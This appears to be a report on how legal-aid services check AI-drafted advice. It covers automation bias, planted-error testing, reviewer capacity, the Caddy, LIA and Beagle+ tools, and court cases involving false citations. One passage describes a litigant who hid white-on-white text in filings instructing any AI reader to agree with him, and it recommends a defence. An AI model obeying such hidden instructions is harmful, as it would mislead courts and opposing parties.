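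A supervisor checking an adviser's draft has several advantages over these caseworkers. She can open the regulations, ask the client a question or correct one sentence without rejecting the rest. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use outside tools, and the caseworkers spent a median of under 40 seconds on a question. They were also generalists, who said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. In the Colorado trial, specialists edited a model's draft questions, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the originals.

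In other ways the test was easier than real review. The right answer was always among the options, whereas nothing in a draft that omits a defence reminds the reviewer of it. Some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion on nearly half the questions, while a supervisor might see an error in only one of every 50 drafts and stop expecting them. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate what share of errors supervisors catch, but it is a good reason not to assume the share is high.

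### Does oversight legitimise bad tools?

If reviewers catch few errors, a rule that requires human oversight may protect the tool more than the people it affects. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He holds that people cannot reliably do what such policies ask, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can defend a system with known faults by pointing to the official who signs off each decision. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the job and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose.

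The EDPS reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It set out a list of mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including these:

- The system will pass unusual cases to a person. It may not, even when its own uncertainty is high, unless someone has built a mechanism for this.
- People and machines together do better than either alone. They can also combine their weaknesses.
- Explanations improve oversight. They can instead give reviewers false confidence.
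- Reviewers know what to do, have the time to do it and are free to disagree.
- Oversight makes up for the system's defects. In practice, it can give an organisation an excuse to skip proper testing.

The regulator illustrates the last assumption with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to notice, but many doctors didn't have the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

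The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers will fail, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". An organisation would have to justify each system in writing, rotate its reviewers, involve more than one person in decisions, publish tests of how well the oversight works and answer for it in court. Laux accepts that these measures would not remove all risk.

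The caseworker experiment supports a second reply, that a tool with imperfect oversight can still be much better than no tool. Taking the chatbot away would have returned the caseworkers to 49%. But this argument is about the average case, and some clients would have received the right answer if the chatbot had not changed their caseworker's mind. The argument also ignores volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about review capacity, points out that serious failures can increase while error rates fall. If the error rate drops from 4% to 2% while a service goes from 1,000 outputs to 3,000, the number of errors rises from 40 to 60.

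Green's objection is strongest where an organisation uses the promise of review to approve a tool that failed its tests. A service can meet much of this objection by counting only the corrections it has measured. If its chatbot gets 85% of answers right and its threshold is 95%, review by lawyers justifies launching only if the service has shown that they raise the final accuracy to 95% at their normal workload and keep serious errors within the limit.

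### Deciding before seeing the output

A reviewer who forms her own view before reading the draft can compare the two. The EDPS recommends considering this for non-urgent tasks, and reports that some radiology departments encourage clinicians to make an initial judgment before seeing the AI's. It says the delay can reduce automation bias but gives no figures. The results on easy questions also make the idea plausible, since caseworkers who would have been right on their own often followed a wrong suggestion.

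Writing a complete answer before reading each draft would cancel most of the time saved. For a tenant's question, the duty lawyer could instead read the tenant's message and note the deadline, the court or agency involved and the next step before opening the draft. If she has written "five days" and the draft gives 20, she has to resolve the conflict and is less likely to accept a number just because it looks plausible.

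A service can also use these notes to count how often its reviewers abandoned a correct first answer after reading the draft, which directly measures automation bias. It can compare that with how often reviewers corrected a wrong first answer after reading the draft.

### Showing the source instead of an explanation

Reviewers need a quick way to check a claim against something other than the output. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping them. Participants judged whether details that an AI system had extracted from science news articles were right. The researchers had made 30% of the details wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

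The paragraphs and the model's explanations both saved time. People given the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as people given the full article, but people given the explanations caught fewer errors. The explanations were one-sided because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, although many commercial tools also produce explanations that support their own answers. The researchers think the full source may still be best for more complex details.

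*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people answering difficult factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so a reviewer's screen should keep such contradictions visible.

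A useful aid can still make people too willing to accept an answer. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which a model highlighted the facts it had used. The highlights helped people check each answer about 15 seconds faster, but also made them more inclined to accept it.

Each deadline, amount and rule in a legal draft should link to the exact sentence in the statute or court guide, with the source's date and jurisdiction visible. The link must open the official source, because a reviewer who checks the draft against a passage the system has retyped is comparing one AI output with another.

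None of this helps a reviewer who only reads the draft. In *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), a lawyer who was new to appeals told the court that he had hired a freelance paralegal to help draft a brief, and had then read, finalised and filed it. The brief cited authorities that did not exist. A careful reader can improve the style of such a document without noticing the false citations.

Hopkins, who has worked in investigations and operational risk in the British public sector, describes a better check in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, someone had filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not produced or certified the filed transcripts. Hopkins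 notes that nobody found the problem by examining the same document more closely.

He also describes a litigant in Connecticut who hid white text on a white background in his court filings. The text instructed any AI system that read it to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the filing. A service that lets users upload documents should show its reviewers the text the system extracted, so that they can see any hidden instructions.

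### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A service can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by adding drafts with known errors to the queue. It can't work this out from ordinary records, because nobody records the errors that reviewers miss. Airport security uses a similar technique called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, it inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether she found or missed them. The EDPS says this keeps screeners alert but does not report how much it improves detection, and the effect may not carry over to legal drafts.

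The method doesn't need that assumption when it is used to measure reviewers' accuracy. Suppose the charity plants 50 wrong drafts over three months and its lawyers catch 35. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. The charity also needs the false correction rate, which is how often reviewers make a correct draft wrong. To measure it, a second lawyer confirms that 200 ordinary drafts are correct before the reviewers see them. If the reviewers introduce errors into 10, the rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%.

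Together, these results give a break-even point of 6.7%, but combining the ends of the two intervals gives a range of about 3% to 14%. A charity whose chatbot is wrong 5% of the time would not yet know whether its review helps. It would still know much more than a service that has never measured anything, and it can keep adding planted drafts to narrow the range.

The details of the test affect the result:

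- The errors should come from real mistakes, including omissions. A draft with an absurd deadline measures very little.
- Serious errors need their own count, and enough examples to make the count meaningful.
- Planted drafts should be rare. If a third of the queue is wrong, reviewers will look harder than they normally do.
- Reviewers should know that the service plants errors, but not when.
- The software must make it impossible to send a planted draft to a user, even if a reviewer approves it.

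When a reviewer misses a planted error, the service should tell her promptly and look for the cause. If three lawyers miss the same outdated rule, the fault is probably in their reference material or the screen they work on. The EDPS warns against scapegoating the last person in the chain, and reviewers who fear punishment may change correct answers to be safe, which raises the false correction rate. The service can also use past failures in training, since the EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

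### Enough time and the authority to refuse

Naito states the time constraint as a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each one takes to review properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. The two duty lawyers in the earlier example were over this limit, with 300 questions a day and two minutes for each. Naito presents the inequality as an untested hypothesis about institutions, but he cites evidence from patent offices. When a promotion cuts an examiner's hours for each application, she searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

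Hiring more reviewers may delay an overload for less time than a manager expects. By one calculation, if the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. One proposal is to limit how much material enters review and make the excess wait. A tenant with an eviction deadline can't wait, so a legal information service should instead answer suitable questions with approved text, and should never quietly shorten the check.

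The case for buying a tool should also account for the time spent checking its output. In Hopkins's example, a tool saves 10 minutes of drafting but creates 15 minutes of checking for an experienced colleague. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took about as long per question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds), even though they did not have to write prompts.

Giving reviewers more time does little good if they aren't allowed to disagree with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a system that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated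 debt notices to welfare recipients, many staff passed notices without proper review, partly because their targets were based on the number they issued.

People may also follow an organisation's interests without being told to. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiments concerned discrimination, so they are only indirect evidence about legal errors, but they suggest that formal authority is not enough if reviewers know which answer their manager wants.

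A service can remove some of the pressure on reviewers to approve drafts. Rejecting a draft should take no more clicks than approving it. If the service asks reviewers why they rejected a draft, it should also ask what they checked when they approve one. Otherwise, approving drafts becomes the easy way to clear the queue. The service should not count approvals toward targets. Reviewers should also be able to stop a class of outputs when they see the same serious error twice.

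### Adding a second reviewer

How much a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The table below uses the same illustrative rates as before, a 70% catch rate and a 5% false correction rate. It assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently and that a third person who looks up the rule always gets it right.

| Arrangement | Errors left in 1,000 outputs if 40 start wrong | If 100 start wrong |
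| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 40 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 60 | 75 |
| Two reviewers, and either can change the output | 97 | 97 |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to a change | 23 | 53 |
| Two reviewers, and a third person settles disagreements | 6 | 11 |

If either reviewer can change an output alone, they catch 91% of the errors but also wrongly change almost 10% of the correct outputs. If both must agree, they wrongly change very few correct outputs but miss about half the errors, which is dangerous when those errors are serious. Sending disagreements to a third person works best in theory. In the first example, that person would have to check about 108 of the 1,000 outputs, so most services could do this only for high-stakes work.

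Reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Two housing lawyers with the same training may both miss the same recent change in the law, and a fluent draft can mislead both of them. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second catches nothing new. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a draft also has another reason to trust it. The EDPS says that a second reviewer who works in parallel, without seeing the first one's decision, is less influenced by it than one who checks that decision. The 1984 audit of the federal workers' compensation programme illustrates how little a second signature can add.

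The second reviewer should therefore have different expertise from the first. For example, a lawyer might check the law while an experienced adviser compares the draft with the client's account and looks for missing facts.

### Making sure the approved version is the one that goes out

A review doesn't help if someone files the wrong version of the document. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal considered a petition full of false citations and arguments, including a case that did not exist. The lawyer said he normally has AI software research and draft a document, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so this time and removed the false citations, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft.

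The court did not decide whether his claim was true. It held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed. On 12 August 2026, it referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

Other lawyers have offered similar explanations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a court order about a lawyer who said he had "inadvertently" filed an early draft containing quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. The same court had already rejected his claim that another false citation was a clerical error. Without a record of versions, an honest lawyer who files the wrong draft has no good way to prove it.

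Hopkins wants each approval tied to a specific version, so that nobody can change the text afterwards unnoticed. Software can do this by calculating a short fingerprint of the approved text and refusing to send any file whose fingerprint differs, so changing even one digit of a date cancels the approval. A small charity without such software can have the reviewer send the reply herself from the screen where she approved it. It can also mark every AI draft "not reviewed" in large type across each page and let only the reviewer remove the mark.

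Version control would not have fixed the Florida petition. The lawyer also gave the court the revised version that he said he had meant to file, and it still didn't mention the law, settled since at least 1979, that the court had no power to hear the petition. He had apparently checked the citations in the draft, but that kind of check can't find a case that the draft leaves out. A reviewer should therefore run at least one search of her own, on the question that would defeat the client's position, before she approves a document for court.

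## Services where an adviser or lawyer checks each answer

Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales, has tested a tool called Caddy that drafts answers for its advisers while they help clients. In the original design, a supervisor checks every answer before the adviser can use it. The network's offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, all in Greater Manchester, developed Caddy with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team.

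### From the adviser's question to the client

A trainee adviser on the phone to a client whose benefit has stopped can type a question into her office's chat software. Caddy then searches GOV.UK, the government's website, and AdviserNet, Citizens Advice's own guidance for advisers. A language model drafts an answer from the results and adds links to the sources.

A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. If she approves it, the adviser receives the answer with any comments. If she rejects it, the adviser sees only her comments, according to the developers' guide, *Introducing Caddy*. This is sensible, because an adviser who has read a plausible wrong answer may find it hard to forget. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in her own words.

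This arrangement has an advantage over a lawyer reading chatbot replies in a queue, because the adviser is still on the phone and can ask the client for a missing fact. But nobody checks what the adviser tells the client. A supervisor might approve "one month from the date on the letter" and the adviser pass it on as "a month from today".

Clients may not know that AI was involved. Baker (2025) reports in *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said callers wouldn't know. Citizens Advice's transparency principle for Caddy requires only that advisers know when they are using AI-generated information.

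### What the trial measured

The developers tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial with advisers. The government's summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of the tool's responses were good enough to go to advisers without revision. Advisers received Caddy's answers in about four minutes, including the supervisor's check.

UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* describes a first rollout to six offices and reports results from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. Advisers with the tool were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The government's summary reports the second result as being 1.5 times more likely to resolve the problem, which is a different claim because an adviser who has passed on a wrong answer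 may sincerely believe that the problem is solved. Neither account gives the underlying percentages, so the second result could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Published accounts also differ on how much time Caddy saved.

| Account | Time saved |
| --- | --- |
| Stanford Legal Design Lab | Response times fell from 10 minutes to four |
| Baker | The average phone call fell from eight minutes to four |
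| i.AI | The time taken to respond to questions halved |

The first row comes from Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, which gives the fall as 50% although it is 60%. Response time is also not the same as call length, since an adviser may spend much of a call listening to the client or explaining the answer. An office deciding whether to adopt Caddy needs to know the total time advisers and supervisors spend on each question, which none of these figures gives.

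The Stanford account also treats the supervisors' 80% approval rate as an accuracy rate. But supervisors miss some errors and may reject a correct answer for being unclear or incomplete, so approval doesn't independently measure correctness. For example, in each of two hypothetical offices, Caddy drafts 1,000 answers and supervisors approve 800.

- In one office, 100 drafts are wrong. Supervisors reject 70 of them, along with 130 correct but unhelpful drafts. Of the 800 they approve, 30 are wrong, or about 4%.
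- In the other, 300 drafts are wrong. Supervisors reject half of these and 50 correct drafts. Of the 800 they approve, 150 are wrong, or about 19%.

Blind rechecks of the approved answers would distinguish these situations. The same experts should also grade the control group's advice. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) suggests a suitable design, non-inferiority testing, which checks whether a new process does as well as the old one within a margin fixed in advance. If Caddy's answers arrive in less than half the time and are wrong no more often, that is a good result.

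The same article reports that people in the control groups of some i.AI trials borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested. It doesn't say whether this happened in the Caddy trial. If it did, the trial probably understated Caddy's effect, because some of the control group used it too.

The incubator does not appear to have published a full evaluation report on Caddy. Its 2025 article links to such a report for another tool, Consult, but for Caddy it links only to a page with "some details" of the evaluation. Until a fuller report appears, the trial is reasonable evidence that advisers liked the tool and got answers quickly, but weak evidence that clients received more accurate advice.

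### The national rollout

In March 2025, Citizens Advice planned to introduce Caddy nationally that year. Stuart Pearson, who led the work in Greater Manchester, said then that the project had received no direct funding and relied on people giving up their time. He thought it would need a more robust arrangement after the pilot (*Building Caddy*, published by SCVO, Scotland's umbrella body for charities).

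The rollout has been slower than planned. The incubator's page *Building better frontline services*, as archived on 2 September 2026, reports that Caddy supports over 40 local offices and that more than 70 others are on a waiting list. The aim is still to reach all 250. The page also gives a 90% approval rating from advisers, which measures how much they like the tool and is separate from the 80% of answers that supervisors approved.

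That page describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed", but the original rule was that a supervisor must review every response. The wording may be loose, or some offices may have relaxed the rule. An office that joins now should find out which answers a supervisor still reviews, because the trial produced its results under the stricter rule.

### Problems in the pilot

Caddy's two sources were reliable but did not cover everything, especially in specialised welfare and debt cases. Restricting a tool to approved sources makes it less likely to invent rules, but it may miss rules that those sources leave out. If AdviserNet doesn't mention an exception, Caddy's draft may match the linked page and still be wrong for the client. A supervisor who only compares the draft with that page will approve it.

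The team is considering adding more sources, but two of them might disagree or one might be out of date. A service can limit this risk by recording the questions its sources don't cover, adding one source at a time, and repeating its tests after each addition.

Vague questions also produced poor answers. "Can the client challenge a benefit decision?" is likely to get a general reply. A useful question would include the benefit, the date of the decision and what the client has already done about it. Citizens Advice plans to train advisers to write better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), which describes a trial at England's education department, warns that staff may need to edit incoming queries for the AI and must be able to recognise inaccurate answers. New advisers may not know which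 facts matter, so a form with boxes for the benefit and the decision date would probably help them more than a course on prompting.

Caddy was meant to relieve a shortage of experienced supervisors, but waiting for them remained a problem because they still had to approve every answer. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves.

### How many supervisors a service needs

To estimate where supervisors' time goes, suppose a service handles 300 questions a day and supervisors reject 20% of the drafts. Approving a draft takes two minutes. Rejecting one and writing a new answer takes 10 minutes, the same as writing an answer from scratch.

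- 240 approved drafts × 2 minutes = 480 minutes, or 8 hours
- 60 rejected drafts × 10 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours

The total is 18 supervisor hours a day. If supervisors wrote all 300 answers by hand, they would need 50 hours.

| Assumptions | Supervisor hours a day |
| --- | --- |
| Supervisors write every answer by hand | 50 |
| 20% rejected, 2 minutes to approve | 18 |
| 10% rejected, 2 minutes to approve | 14 |
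| 40% rejected, 2 minutes to approve | 26 |
| 20% rejected, 4 minutes to approve | 26 |

Two minutes is not long to open a source, check a deadline and look for a missing exception. If a proper check takes four minutes, the service still saves 24 hours of work a day compared with writing answers by hand. A manager therefore has little reason to push supervisors to approve faster, especially since the longer check will probably catch more errors.

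But the comparison with 50 hours may overstate the time Caddy saves supervisors. Before Caddy, advisers looked up many answers themselves and took their harder questions to a supervisor. If supervisors used to answer only 100 of the 300 questions, at 10 minutes each, they spent under 17 hours a day. Sending all 300 through Caddy would increase their work slightly, to 18 hours, although advisers would save time and supervisors would check more answers. On these assumptions, the tool saves supervisors time only if they previously answered more than 108 questions a day.

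Questions also arrive unevenly. If all 300 come in over six hours, three supervisors can do the 18 hours of work only if they are never idle. In practice, some minutes would bring no questions and others several, so a backlog would build up. Call centres estimate these waits with a formula called Erlang C, which assumes that calls arrive at random. With four supervisors on duty, the formula gives an average wait of just under two minutes before a check begins. With five, the wait is under half a minute. A service that wants prompt checks therefore has to pay for about 30 hours of supervision to get 18 hours of work done.

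### Letting advisers approve their own answers

Self-approval would let advisers use some answers without waiting for a supervisor to agree, which would help clients who are on the phone. An experienced adviser who asks Caddy to confirm the usual steps in a familiar kind of case may already know enough to judge the reply.

An adviser who needed to ask a question may not be able to judge the answer. If she has misunderstood the client's problem, she will ask the wrong question and approve a sound answer to it. A supervisor might notice that the question doesn't make sense. Experience may also offer little protection, since years in the job made little difference to accuracy in the experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers.

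Self-approval also saves less supervisor time than it appears to. Low-risk questions usually have good drafts, which take two minutes to approve. If advisers approve 90 of these a day themselves, supervisors save three hours. Halving the rejection rate from 20% to 10% would save them four hours a day, because they spend more time rewriting answers than approving them. A service short of supervisors should therefore improve its sources and its question form before it lets advisers approve their own answers.

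If the service then goes ahead, it should define the low-risk topics itself and not leave this to the adviser during a call. Supervisors should still check any answer that involves a deadline, a home or the loss of a benefit. Permission to self-approve should also depend on the adviser's record in each topic, since someone who knows energy bills well may know little about immigration. Caddy's dashboard already tracks the subjects advisers ask about, and it could show where an adviser has enough experience to be assessed. Supervisors would still need to recheck a random share of self-approved answers.

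Some areas of advice may require a supervisor in any case. Pearson explained that Caddy was compatible with the accreditation scheme for immigration advice because a supervisor working within that scheme validated every answer. Letting advisers approve answers themselves would remove that safeguard.

### A bank of vetted answers

Citizens Advice also wants to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review. The argument is that supervisors shouldn't have to check the same answer hundreds of times. One thorough check may be cheaper and safer.

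Suppose a bank of 200 answers covers half of a service's 300 daily questions. Over 250 working days, those answers would be used 37,500 times, and approving each use separately, at two minutes each, would take supervisors 1,250 hours. Two specialists could instead each spend an hour on each answer in the bank. That would take 400 hours and leave the service 850 hours to keep the answers up to date.

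The danger is that a mistake in one answer now reaches many people. If the 200 answers were used equally, each would go to nearly 190 clients a year. An ordinary supervisor's error usually affects one client, and another supervisor may give the next client the right answer.

The service should therefore not build the bank from answers that supervisors approved during calls. A supervisor may have approved an answer in two minutes for a particular client, knowing that she lived in Wales or had no children. If the answer is saved without those facts, it may be wrong for the next client. Repeated approval doesn't prove much either, since ten supervisors may have checked the same outdated page. Pearson has said that Citizens Advice plans to automate "consistently correct" responses, and supervisors' approvals would be an easy but poor way to identify them.

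Each stored answer needs a named owner, an expiry date and a list of facts the adviser must confirm before using it. An answer that states a benefit rate should expire when the rates next change, even if nobody has reported a problem. The tool should show the approved wording unchanged.

The Stanford account suggests that a successful bank could let Citizens Advice offer Caddy directly to clients for basic legal questions. The Greater Manchester offices have already built Sparky, a public chatbot for energy advice. According to their award nomination in Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025), they were working with the national organisation on how Sparky could form part of a client-facing Caddy. Offering Caddy directly to clients would depart sharply from one of its founding rules, that clients must always speak to a human. It would also remove the adviser, who can now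 notice when a correct answer doesn't fit the caller.

### Draft letters in debt and housing advice

AI can also write up advice that a person has already given. National Debtline, run by the British charity Money Advice Trust, sends clients a letter after an advice call, setting out the advice and their next steps. These letters have been automated and generic. The charity built a tool that drafts personal letters using a model trained on call transcripts, client records and examples of good letters.

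*Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) reports on two pilots in which the tool produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send without changes, a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing, and the remaining 8% or less needed more work. Joseph, the charity's director of strategy, concludes that outputs must always be reviewed for inaccuracies and assumptions.

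The adviser who took the call can check the letter well because she knows what the client told her and would notice if it included a debt that nobody had mentioned. But if she gave wrong advice during the call, a letter that accurately reports the call will repeat it and she will probably approve it, so "ready to send" doesn't mean that the advice was right. To catch such mistakes, a second adviser would have to compare a sample of letters with the call recordings and the rules.

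The letters may also not save staff time. The old ones went out automatically, according to Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026), so reading and editing each new draft could add to advisers' work. The likely benefit is that clients understand their letters better and act on them. The charity plans to test this effect, and the result will matter more than the share of letters advisers left unchanged.

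Stanford students built a prototype for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, California, that interviews tenants with disabilities and drafts letters asking their landlords for adjustments, such as an exception to a ban on pets. An attorney receives each draft with a summary or transcript of the interview and must approve every letter. The transcript is useful because it lets the attorney look for facts that the letter leaves out.

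Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) estimates that an attorney would spend 10 to 20 minutes reviewing a draft, compared with two or three hours writing a letter from scratch. The project team did not measure either time. Often, though, the society gives tenants a template and asks them to write the letter themselves, and attorneys don't always review the result thoroughly. In those cases, the tool might save attorneys little time or even create more work for them, but it would probably produce a better letter. That could still make it worthwhile, since an estimated 15,000 calls a year to the society's hotline never reach help.

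### Garfield and the limits of checking everything

In May 2025, the SRA announced that it had authorised Garfield, an AI-based debt recovery firm. It had sought reassurance that the firm had processes to check the quality of its work, and noted that these included closer oversight of claims during the launch phase. The SRA did not say that a lawyer must check each output, and it gave no sample size, error limit or end date for the launch phase. It also pointed out that regulated firms must carry insurance, which can compensate a client for an error that the checks miss.

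Garfield's clients, who must approve each step, also check the work. A plumber chasing an unpaid invoice can confirm the amount, the date and the customer's name better than any solicitor could, but he usually can't tell whether the letter makes the right legal demand. The customer who receives the letter doesn't check it, although an error may harm him.

The Law Gazette noted at launch that the founder's practice of checking every output would clearly not be viable if the system took off. Garfield offered its simplest product, a "polite chaser" letter, for £2. If a solicitor's time costs £60 an hour, two minutes of checking would use up the whole fee.

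Garfield's founder, Philip Young, said the SRA was continuing "to keep an eye on" the firm, according to Legal Futures. The firm's later growth and its win at trial are weak evidence of its error rate, because many people who receive a debt claim never contest it. To support its planned move to sampling, Garfield would need to publish how many errors Young found when he read everything, and how many of those errors clients had already approved.

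## Public chatbots that answer without a prior check

Nobody checks the answers of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, before users read them. DSIT, the department behind it, is open about this. In the human review entry of its official record for the tool, DSIT explains that users can see which web pages informed an answer and that the tool encourages them to check those pages.

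An operator that doesn't check each answer before the public sees it can still have lawyers approve the source material, restrict the system to answering from that material, send urgent cases to a person, and have staff read conversations afterwards.

### One eviction question, four controls

At six on a Friday evening, the tenant types "got eviction papers how long do i have" into the charity's chatbot. She received the papers on Wednesday and has five days to answer, so her deadline is Monday.

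LIA, the chatbot that Legal Aid of North Carolina launched in July 2024, bases its answers on approved documents. Staff turned the self-help guides on the organisation's website into Word files sorted by topic. The organisation's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025) explains that staff in each practice area keep the content accurate and can change it by editing the files. After Hurricane Helene hit the state in 2024, they added disaster relief information within days.

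A source can fail because a rule changed and nobody was responsible for updating the page. It can also fail when every sentence is correct, because a lawyer approves the whole page but the chatbot uses only pieces of it. Software splits the pages into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to a language model that writes the reply. If a passage reads "You have 20 days to answer" but has lost its heading, "Ordinary civil claims", a tenant whose case has a different deadline gets the wrong answer.

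GOV.UK Chat's developers guard against this by splitting pages at their headings and giving the model those headings with each passage, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A charity can also have its lawyers read each passage on its own, as the system will use it.

Das and colleagues found unsupported claims in at least 8% of the answers from systems that draw only on vetted documents, so Legal Aid of North Carolina goes too far in claiming that this method avoids hallucinations. LIA is also instructed to reply "I don't know" when a question falls outside its documents. That rule is sensible, but it wouldn't stop the 20-day answer, because the system has found a passage that seems to fit.

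A chatbot should hand the user over to a person when the user mentions "eviction papers". Such triggers can miss urgent cases. Duke Law reports that auditors of the Nevada court chatbot recommended that it detect high-risk situations better and give specific suggestions, such as calling 911 or child protective services.

Even if the trigger works and the chatbot gives the tenant the helpline number, nobody picks up on a Friday evening. Office hours may be little better, since roughly 400,000 people contact Legal Aid of North Carolina's helpline each year, or about 1,600 per working day, according to the public radio station WFDD (2024). If the charity's chatbot sends 50 urgent tenants a day to lawyers who can speak to 30, the other 20 may spend the last days they have to act waiting for a call instead of looking for help elsewhere.

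The chatbot should check the helpline's hours and queue before it offers to transfer a tenant to a person. If nobody is free before Monday, it should add the answer form, the filing instructions and the court clerk's number to the approved text on deadlines, and tell the tenant to file without waiting for a call. Staff should sort the queue by deadline and count a hand-over as complete only when the tenant has spoken to someone.

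Reviewing conversations comes last. If the chatbot told the tenant she had 20 days and a reviewer reads the conversation on Thursday, the correction will help only later tenants. The charity probably can't warn her, because it doesn't know who she is. It could invite users who mention a deadline to leave a phone number, and have someone read those conversations first thing the next working day. A call on Monday morning would still be in time. But keeping phone numbers creates a record of who has a legal problem, and Porcaro wants such services to protect users' data from government subpoenas as well as commercial use. The charity should store the number separately and delete it soon after the check.

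### How much of the traffic anyone reads

Reviewers at Legal Aid of North Carolina look at LIA's user sessions only "occasionally", to find trends and gaps in the content. Users can also rate each interaction from one to five stars and leave a comment. These ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, because a tenant who got a clear, friendly but wrong answer would rate it before the court ruled against her. The organisation notes that LIA's replies to non-legal messages, such as "I'm overwhelmed during my case", often get high ratings.

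Porcaro's students analysed LIA sessions from its first six months. Jeff Kelly, the organisation's board chair, says their audit helped turn a "minimum viable product" into a robust public resource. An audit like this can find patterns that occasional reading misses, but it came too late for the people who used LIA in those six months. It also predates LIA 2.0, which Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) announced in November 2025. LIA 2.0 has a new architecture, so it needs its own testing.

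The People's Law School, a charity in British Columbia, has gone much further with its chatbot, Beagle+. Volunteer lawyers check the website content it uses to answer questions. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* describes how, in November 2023, before the launch, the team compared several combinations of model, settings and instructions on 42 real questions from the public, many of them difficult. After the launch, the charity's lawyers read every conversation to check that the answers were accurate and helpful. People's Law School's *Beagle+ is generating attention* adds that the team was trying out a second AI tool to assess the conversations alongside the lawyers.

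Reading every conversation would take fairly little staff time. Legal Aid of North Carolina reported 15,000 LIA conversations in roughly the first year. Beagle+ has handled a similar number since February 2024, with a content-review team equal to about 0.4 of a full-time post, according to Citizen Portal. At four minutes per conversation, the top of LeMAJ's estimate for checking one legal answer, 15,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours. For LIA, that is well under one full-time post, although long conversations would take more time.

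The published results for Beagle+ mostly concern satisfaction. About 82% of respondents rated it helpful, and that rose to about 90% across roughly 1,000 interactions after the team moved to a newer model, GPT-4.1. People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* compares Beagle+'s 2024 score of 79% with a national survey in which 77% of people found legal professionals helpful. The two groups may have had very different problems, and neither figure measures how often the help was right. The lawyers' verdicts on the conversations would be much better evidence.

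A service that can't read every conversation should draw two samples. If the charity has 1,300 conversations a month, staff could check those that mention court papers within one working day, and also read 100 drawn at random from the rest. The urgent set finds dangerous errors quickly, and the random set shows how often the chatbot is wrong on ordinary questions. If staff read only conversations with low ratings or software warnings, they will miss wrong answers that nobody noticed.

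### Why operators delayed or closed their chatbots

The Alaska Court System held back its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which helps people with probate, the process of settling a dead person's estate. A consultant on the project said the three-month job had taken well over a year and three months. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said "we need to be 100% accurate", which she said was very difficult with the technology. Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions* quotes both. Perlo (2026), in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, attributes the delays to hallucinations and other unexpected results.

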